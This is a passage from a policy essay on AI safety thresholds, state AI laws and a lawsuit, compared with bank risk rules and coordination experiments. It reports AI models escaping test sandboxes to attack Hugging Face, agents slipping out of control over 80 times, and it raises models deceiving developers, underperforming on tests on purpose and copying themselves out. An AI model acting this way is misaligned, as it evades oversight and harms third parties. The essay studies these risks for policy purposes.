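The fines are also small. California's maximum of $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue for a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, and 26 minutes for one with $20 billion. The EU's 3% is 11 days of revenue for either company. If delaying a model would lose a company $50 million, it would need to expect 50 maximum fines in California for the fines alone to justify the delay. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and may expose internal documents, but SB 53's fines are too low to make a promise to halt development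 much more credible.

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about wording, even though small fines should also limit how much companies gain from vague wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its Preparedness Framework required.

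OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. The alleged ambiguity gave OpenAI a defense that a clearer rule would not have.

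The legal framework that OpenAI published three months later does not contain the disputed requirement. It also leaves more to judgment. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but gives no test scores for them, and decides whether a model has crossed one by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it cites this practice as an example of past caution and doesn't promise to continue it.

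One of the more concrete statements is that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted network access by default. OpenAI could argue that it kept this promise even though the models that attacked Hugging Face got out, because they had been running in such a sandbox. A commitment to a procedure is easier to keep than a commitment to a result, and a company's lawyers will probably prefer it.

Two other companies' frameworks became less exact after SB 53 took effect. About eight weeks later, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and xAI removed its two numerical limits within six months of the law taking effect. These changes are weak evidence that companies write vaguer frameworks when those frameworks are legally binding, because other explanations, such as competition in Anthropic's case, are at least as plausible.

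The laws have also made some commitments broader or firmer. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI has not set tiers for manipulation and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The legal framework measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each new model. It also commits OpenAI to review the framework every year and publish a list of material changes. This evidence suggests that the laws have done more to make companies document their decisions than to clarify the thresholds.

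According to the New York State Senate, an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act addressed vague wording by requiring developers to write their rules with enough "detail and specificity" for a third party to tell whether they had followed them. The amended section on frameworks requires only that a developer describe its approach "in detail", and a long description can still leave it unclear whether the developer followed its rules.

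### The breach that nobody had to report

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought Newsom should have signed his earlier bill.

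The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, from either a loss of control or tampering with a model's weights, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that none of these three applied to the breach. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The institute doubted that the breach clearly met all of these conditions.

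The reporting threshold therefore missed this case. It also excludes most near misses, so the state loses one of the few available checks on a risk estimate. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because its law defines incidents the same way. Both states keep the reports they receive confidential and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

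In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor for model behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Because this definition depends on what the model did and not on how many people died, it would apply to a breach like July's while the damage was still small.

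### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the breach, but not under SB 53. The title page of the California Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But California is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. California also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, neither of which SB 53's section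 on penalties provides for.

California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while ignoring signs that they had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the breach.

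California does not have to prove that any model crossed a capability threshold, because it can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what happened to other people's computers. The case may therefore show whether courts will punish broken safety promises, but not how they would interpret an ambiguous threshold. It could also make other companies more careful about what they promise. That would reduce false assurances but might leave outsiders with fewer specific commitments to check.

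### Compared with a bank supervisor

Under the 1996 Basel rules, a supervisor approved a bank's VaR model, compared its figures with actual results, and raised the bank's capital requirement if the model made too many errors. The AI laws provide only parts of this:

| Supervisor's function | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the model or threshold before use | No | No | No |
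| Check results | Receives the developer's own summaries and reports of serious incidents | Same, with faster incident reports | Receives reports, and can test models itself |
| Raise the cost after errors | Fines for broken commitments, not wrong thresholds | Same, with higher fines for repeat violations | Can fine a company or order it to restrict or withdraw a model |

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations, but they can report only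 what the company has noticed or recorded.

The EU has the strongest powers because it can obtain its own evidence about a model and act on it. None of the three laws has an equivalent of the Basel multiplier, which could rise even if a bank had followed every rule. A developer whose threshold misses a dangerous model therefore does not automatically face a stricter threshold or larger safety margin for the next one.

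New York may develop something closer to bank supervision. Its new AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, and developers will pay its running costs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the department has broad power to write rules. It could use that power to ask for more evidence about how well thresholds work.

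## What the cases share and where they differ

Bank supervisors let banks calculate their own risk figures but set the penalties for bad ones. AI companies mostly control both the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them.

| Case | Was the number accurate? | Did it trigger action? | Who could change it? | Who checked it? | What did breaking it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rule, from 1996 | Too high in calm markets, too low in the 1998 crisis | Yes, required capital followed VaR | Banks, if a supervisor approved the model | Supervisors, through backtests | Up to a third more capital |
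| UBS, 2007 to 2008 | Far too low | Barely, because the worst holdings hardly counted | The bank | The bank and its supervisor | Up to a third more capital, however many exceptions |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | The new model showed half the risk of the old one | A higher limit, then a new model | The bank | An internal group, in a hurry | Nothing automatic |
| Anthropic's thresholds, 2023 to 2026 | Unclear | Stronger safeguards in 2025, but no compulsory pause | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside reviews | No fixed penalty |
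| OpenAI's Critical threshold, 2026 | Probably right about Astra, but arguably missed the July models | Stricter controls and a partial halt | OpenAI | OpenAI | No fixed penalty |
| Estimates of biological and cyber risk | Mostly untestable | No known release decision | The researchers | Trials of single steps | Nothing, as no limit depended on them |
| Proposed perplexity limit | Reflects only part of a model's ability | Not adopted | Not settled | Each company scores itself | Not settled |
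| California's SB 53 | Depends on each company's threshold | Not for the July breach | The company | The state, mostly from companies' own reports | Up to $1 million per violation |

Whether the organizations acted depended only loosely on whether their measurements were accurate. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards based on results they could not confirm, while JPMorgan replaced a figure that had correctly shown risk rising. How burdensome the response was seems to have mattered more. Both AI companies added filters and monitoring on weak evidence, but Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and OpenAI carried out only part of its promised halt.

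It also mattered who controlled the rule. No bank could lower the Basel multiplier, so a run of exceptions had consequences for a bank even if it disagreed with the result. In most of the other cases, the organization that would have been penalized for a breach could rewrite the measure or the limit. We can't infer how often organizations do this from eight cases, especially when several are known only because something went wrong.

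### Rules against biased judgment

A simple model shows when an inaccurate rule is still better than case-by-case judgment. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose every new AI model has a true level of danger, measured in points, and the company wants its safeguards to match. The company can follow a rule based on test scores, which has a random error with a standard deviation (σ) of 3 points. Or its executives can judge each model themselves. They know things the tests leave out, so their random error is only 1 point, but commercial pressure makes them underrate the danger by b points on average. If the loss from a mistake is the square of the error, the expected losses are

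rule: σ² = 3² = 9

judgment: b² + 1²

Under strong pressure, with b = 4, judgment has an expected loss of 17 and the rule is better. With b = 2, judgment has an expected loss of 5 and the rule is worse. The two are equal when b is the square root of 8, about 2.8. The rule is equally inaccurate in every case, so the company can't decide whether to use it from its accuracy alone.

Executives who must follow the rule may still influence its result, for example by choosing tests on which the model does badly or by rewording the threshold. If they lower the reading by m points, the rule's expected loss rises to σ² + m².

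| | Strong pressure (b = 4) | Weak pressure (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 17 | 5 |
| Rule, no manipulation | 9 | 9 |
| Rule, lowered by half the bias | 13 | 10 |
| Rule, lowered by the whole bias | 25 | 13 |

Under strong pressure, the rule loses its advantage over judgment once the company can lower the reading by more than 2.8 points, or about 71% of its bias. If the company can lower the reading by the whole bias, the rule is worse than judgment at any level of pressure, because it has the same bias and more noise.

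Manipulation also tends to increase with pressure, as Begley and colleagues found at banks short of equity. Those banks' VaR responded less to past market volatility, which suggests that they used their freedom to choose volatility estimates. So a company has the most reason to bend a rule when the rule is most useful.

Unintended bias, such as that from tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, adds to the loss in the same way.

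### Why commitment matters even without bias

Economists have debated for decades whether monetary policy should follow rules or policymakers' judgment. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives several reasons for preferring rules, including that policymakers know too little to adjust the economy well and that they may have interests of their own, such as the revenue a government gets from creating money. The second reason is closest to the model above.

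Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave a different reason, which applies even when a policymaker means well and knows exactly what each policy will do. People act now on what they expect the policymaker to do later. A policymaker who makes the best choice at each moment ignores this effect, because by then people have already acted.

Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build. If the government could commit to never protecting the houses, rational people would not build them and nobody would need the dams and levees.

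Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

where λ is a positive constant. A government that is free to choose each year will be tempted to surprise people with extra inflation. People come to expect it, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment than if the government had been bound to keep prices stable.

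An AI company can have a similar problem with its own staff. Suppose a product team could build safeguards alongside a new model for $20 million from its own budget. If it doesn't, the company will later have to choose between a delay that costs $100 million and a release with $60 million of expected harm, and it will choose the release. The team expects this and saves its $20 million, so the company accepts $60 million of expected harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If the team believed that the company would delay the model, it would build the safeguards and there would be no delay.

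An inaccurate threshold can still make a team prepare safeguards, but only if the team believes the company will keep to it. Anthropic says its ASL-3 requirement made it develop better classifiers, which is consistent with this. Staff who have seen their company rewrite a threshold as its models got close have less reason to prepare for the next one.

### Two companies and one limit

Suppose two companies are each about to build a more dangerous model, and each must decide whether to hold back. The first number in each cell is Company A's payoff and the second is Company B's.

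| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A proceeds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hold back, neither gains by changing its mind, because proceeding alone pays 2 instead of 3. But if both proceed, neither gains by stopping alone either. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then on average

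holding back pays 3p

proceeding pays 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

A should hold back if p is more than one-half.

A shared number can settle these expectations. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate on an option, now called a focal point, simply because it stands out and everyone expects everyone else to choose it. A limit of 0.70 on log-perplexity could be a focal point even if 0.72 or 0.68 would be safer, provided that each company expects the other to stop there.

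If proceeding alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the number is no longer enough to make both companies hold back. Each does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 3 each they get from holding back to the 1 each they get from proceeding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it takes an expected penalty of more than 1 for proceeding to make holding back the better choice. If the chance of detecting a breach is only 50%, the penalty itself has to be more than 2. Outsiders can't easily tell which game the companies are in, because a company that intends to proceed alone has good reason to say it would stop if its rivals did.

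A vague limit can prevent cooperation even in the first game. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B sincerely intends to stop at the limit. If the limit is clear, A's average payoff is 2.1 for holding back and 1.7 for proceeding, so A holds back. If the limit is vague, a sincere B might still decide that its model is below it. If there is a 70% chance that B reads the limit as A does, the chance that B stops falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Proceeding is then slightly better for A, although both companies prefer to stop. Vagueness also makes penalties harder to apply, because a company that ignored the limit can claim to have read it differently.

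*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested a related problem on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Students first made non-binding pledges of how many chips they would buy. The experiment varied how much they knew about how many chips the group needed to avoid the loss.

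| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups out of ten that avoided it | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0, though one group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

The sudden failure between the second and third rows is close to what theory predicts. A student who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95 after losing the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, buying one fewer adds 1/w to the chance of losing €15. Buying the chip is therefore worthwhile only if €15 ÷ w is more than €0.95, or w is below about 15.8. This condition is met with a range of 10 chips but not with a range of 20.

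This is a warning for AI companies, but it concerns uncertainty about the danger itself. The experiment presented the tipping point as a fact of nature that the players could not negotiate. AI companies could agree on a clear limit without knowing where the danger begins, and a company that thinks the limit is far too cautious has a reason to exceed it, however exact it is. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when uncertainty is large, cooperation needs some form of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions that helped protect the ozone layer.

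In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell review earlier experiments in which an uncertain threshold was still better than none. In their own experiment, with 750 people in groups of five, uncertainty reduced players' total contributions when they had to give about three-quarters of their tokens to reach the expected threshold, but made no significant difference when they had to give about half.

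Hurlstone and colleagues also warned some groups halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. Those groups gave more and would have been more likely to avoid the danger as first described. But they did not give significantly more than groups that had aimed at the harder target from the start, and the warning may come too late to keep them from crossing the newly revealed threshold. AI companies that wait for a clear warning before agreeing on a limit could have the same problem, especially if development has sped up in the meantime.

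### How far the comparison with banks goes

Banks had several advantages that AI companies lack. For example, they and their supervisors could use daily trading results to estimate the size of the errors in VaR. Nobody can reliably estimate σ or b for AI, so a company can use the model of rules and judgment to see what the choice depends on, but not to decide which choice to make.

Trading losses and the capital that protects against them are both measured in money, so supervisors could set a penalty roughly equal to what a bank saved by understating its risk. An AI company has to compare months of delay with a small chance of many deaths, and people who agree on the probability may still disagree about the decision.

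The capital charge rose and fell smoothly with VaR, so a bank whose figure was 10% too low usually held about 10% too little capital. By contrast, a model that scores just below a threshold for stopping development may get none of the extra protection. A small error can therefore determine whether a model near the threshold gets that protection, but it makes no difference for other models. Companies can reduce this problem by adding protections in steps, such as monitoring first, then restricting access, and halting development only at the highest level.

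Outside supervisors could reject a bank's model and raise its capital requirement. METR's reviewers can criticize Anthropic's conclusions, but they depend on the company for their evidence and have no power to make it act.

Harm to banks was mostly recoverable, though at great expense. In *Report on The Risks of Financial Modeling, VaR and the Economic Breakdown*, Taleb (2009) told Congress that the International Monetary Fund estimated the banking system's losses at more than $4 trillion, and that taxpayers would pay for much of it. But regulators were able to revise the rules after 2008 and try again. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed millions of people, improving the threshold afterward would not reverse the harm.

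A shared VaR limit can make banks sell into a falling market and deepen the fall, whereas several AI companies pausing together would not make their models more dangerous. But if the companies used the same tests, they could all overlook the same danger.

These differences make the failures of VaR more relevant to AI than its successes. Banks skewed their risk measures and trusted them too much even though they had daily results and a supervisor. AI companies have neither, so they are probably at least as likely to do the same. The capital rule's main strength was a safety factor that supervisors could raise after errors, but this depended on feedback and authority that AI thresholds lack.

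### False confidence

Taleb's strongest argument against VaR applies even to people who understand its faults. Bankers often said VaR was harmless because they knew its limits. Taleb replied that it led them to take more risk anyway, through anchoring. In one experiment cited in the testimony, German judges rolled dice before sentencing, and those who rolled a high number gave sentences 50% longer.

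The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a similar result when judges set a fine for a noisy business. The median fine was $1,000 when the business was called Roadhouse 58. When it was called Roadhouse 11,866, the median was $1,683, and seven judges set the fine at exactly $11,866.

Anchoring may be stronger when a number looks exact. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a finance executive who faced many questions whenever he answered "about 5%". When he started bringing a stack of printouts to meetings, pointing to a random line and answering "4.96%", the questions stopped. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how precision can discourage people from asking where a number came from.

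None of these experiments tested VaR or an estimate of AI risk. A dice roll has nothing to do with the right criminal sentence, whereas even a poor risk estimate usually contains some information. The experiments show that professionals can be influenced by a number they ought to ignore, but not that they would make better decisions about risk without a risk estimate.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that question more directly. They gave national security officials and members of the public fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Some read the chances of success and other key facts in words, such as "likely", and others read the equivalent percentages. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for the proposal and their support for waiting for more information.

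People who saw percentages were generally more cautious than people who saw words, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers create false confidence. Among 199 officials who considered one version of the hostage rescue, average support for the mission was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Members of the public were also less willing to act when they saw percentages. In the other group of 208 officials, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference that could be due to chance.

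In a second experiment, however, people estimated probabilities themselves, and those who had to use numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words. The effect was strongest among the worst forecasters. At an AI company, staff often estimate the risk and executives use the estimate to decide on a release. The study suggests that the executives may be able to use numbers fairly safely, but that the staff who produce them need more help.

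Brief training might provide some of that help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence, which two minutes of training reduced significantly. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of pressure to release a model.

The best defense of numbers is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Chiefs' report to President Kennedy said only that the invasion had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected this to be read as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. The 30% estimate might have been wrong, but Kennedy could hardly have mistaken it for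 good odds.

This reply is convincing when the alternative to a number is a vague word for the same risk, but weaker when the number leaves out most of the danger. Friedman and his coauthors compared two ways of expressing the same probability, so their experiment could not show what happens when the number is badly wrong. A UBS manager with no risk figure for the bank's mortgage securities might have asked more questions than one who saw a VaR near zero.

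### Michael Power's critique

A similar concern led the accounting professor Michael Power (2009) to a broader criticism of enterprise risk management in *The risk management of nothing*. In this approach, an organization identifies all its risks, sets a "risk appetite" for how much it will accept, and uses controls to stay within it. Power thought a poor understanding of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis.

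Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a detailed review of the essay, explains Power's reasoning that an organization doesn't have a single appetite for risk, because its sales staff and auditors want different things, and that setting one number hides this disagreement. Power wanted organizations to treat risk appetite as a continuing negotiation about values and incentives as well as measurements.

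Power's larger complaint was that rules auditors can check require records and forms, which take up much of the staff's time. The work is tiring but reassuring, and Power called it "a defence against anxiety". Imagining what else could go wrong is less comfortable, so people put it off. The controls also focus on each organization separately and can miss dangers that arise from the connections between organizations. Power concluded that, at worst, the security these controls provide is an illusion.

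This criticism would still apply if every number were accurate. A company could test each model correctly, record the results as the law requires, and never discuss a danger outside its listed categories. California's SB 53 may encourage this, because a requirement to publish a document is easier to enforce than a requirement to think carefully.

But Power's alternative also needs something to start it. Goldman's useful 2006 meeting about its mortgage losses, for example, happened because daily results did not match the bank's risk models. A crude number can be a good reason to start a discussion, as long as the people involved don't treat it as the answer.

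### Making an inaccurate threshold safer

A safety margin is the simplest protection against error, but its value depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose errors in the earlier model are normally distributed and the company acts 3 points before the threshold. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the margin doubles the rule's expected loss from 9 to 18. If an error that underrates danger is ten times as bad as an equal error in the other direction, the margin cuts the loss from about 50 to 24. Judgment under weak pressure, which beat the rule when both kinds of error were weighted equally, has a loss of about 50 under this weighting. Executives could add a margin to their own judgment, but the pressure that biases them also discourages this.

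Using several measures can also reduce misses. Suppose three tests each miss 20% of dangerous models, and the company acts if any one of them flags a model. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models will get past all three. But false alarms also increase. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, about 14% of safe models will be flagged by at least one. The benefit largely disappears if the tests share a weakness, for example if a model deliberately does badly on all of them. Different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, incidents and outside reviews, are therefore more useful than three similar tests.

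Thresholds should also have expiry dates, because they can become outdated even if nobody changes them. INSEAD Knowledge describes how banks' VaR fell when the financial crisis dropped out of their five-year data window, although the underlying risk had not changed. An AI threshold can similarly become misleading as attackers get better at using models. A fixed review date also makes it less likely that a company will first reconsider the threshold when a valuable model is about to cross it.

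An expiry date could make matters worse if the threshold simply lapsed, because the company could then easily escape it. A safer rule would keep the old threshold in force until an outside reviewer had compared it with the new one on the same models. If a change is proposed when a model is already close to the threshold, the company could keep the old threshold for that model and apply the new one only to later models, unless the new one is stricter.

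Outside checks matter most when a company gains from giving the wrong answer. Begley and colleagues draw on the economics of crime, which suggests that authorities don't need to catch every offense if the penalties are high enough. But a delayed penalty deters less. A bank could save scarce capital now and pay the penalty later. Similarly, an AI company could gain a lead over its rivals and pay a fine after the lead has made it richer. A check before release avoids this delay if the reviewer can see the evidence and can delay the release.

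None of these measures will prevent every failure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' policies focus on prevention and include too little about what everyone should do when prevention fails. If safeguards have a 99% chance of containing each dangerous model, and the chances are independent, there is about a 50% chance of at least one failure after 69 models.

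Power made a similar point in 2009, recommending that risk managers learn from business continuity management, which plans how an organization will keep working after a disaster. Mengesha extends the idea to several organizations. If a model copied itself out of a company's systems, the company, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of essential services might all need to respond. At present, they could end up discussing their plans for the first time during the emergency.

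Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, kept by a public authority. An independent panel would help by writing scenarios, and each organization would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organizations might also have to post bonds and lose them if they failed to act as promised. Other fields already use parts of this approach. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks quickly, and the nuclear industry has a standard scale for describing accidents.

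Such plans could make an inaccurate threshold less dangerous, because some people would still be prepared if it failed. They also require less agreement than a common limit, since two companies can disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely and still agree on whom to call if one begins. For the July breach, a plan could have specified who should warn Hugging Face and how quickly, though it would have been useless until somebody noticed the attack.

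Mengesha acknowledges that a registry could create false confidence of its own. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, regulated companies might influence the choice, and organizations might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out. Regular drills would reveal some of these problems. If a company claims in its plan that it can shut down a model within an hour, the authority could ask it to do so on a test system and time the shutdown.
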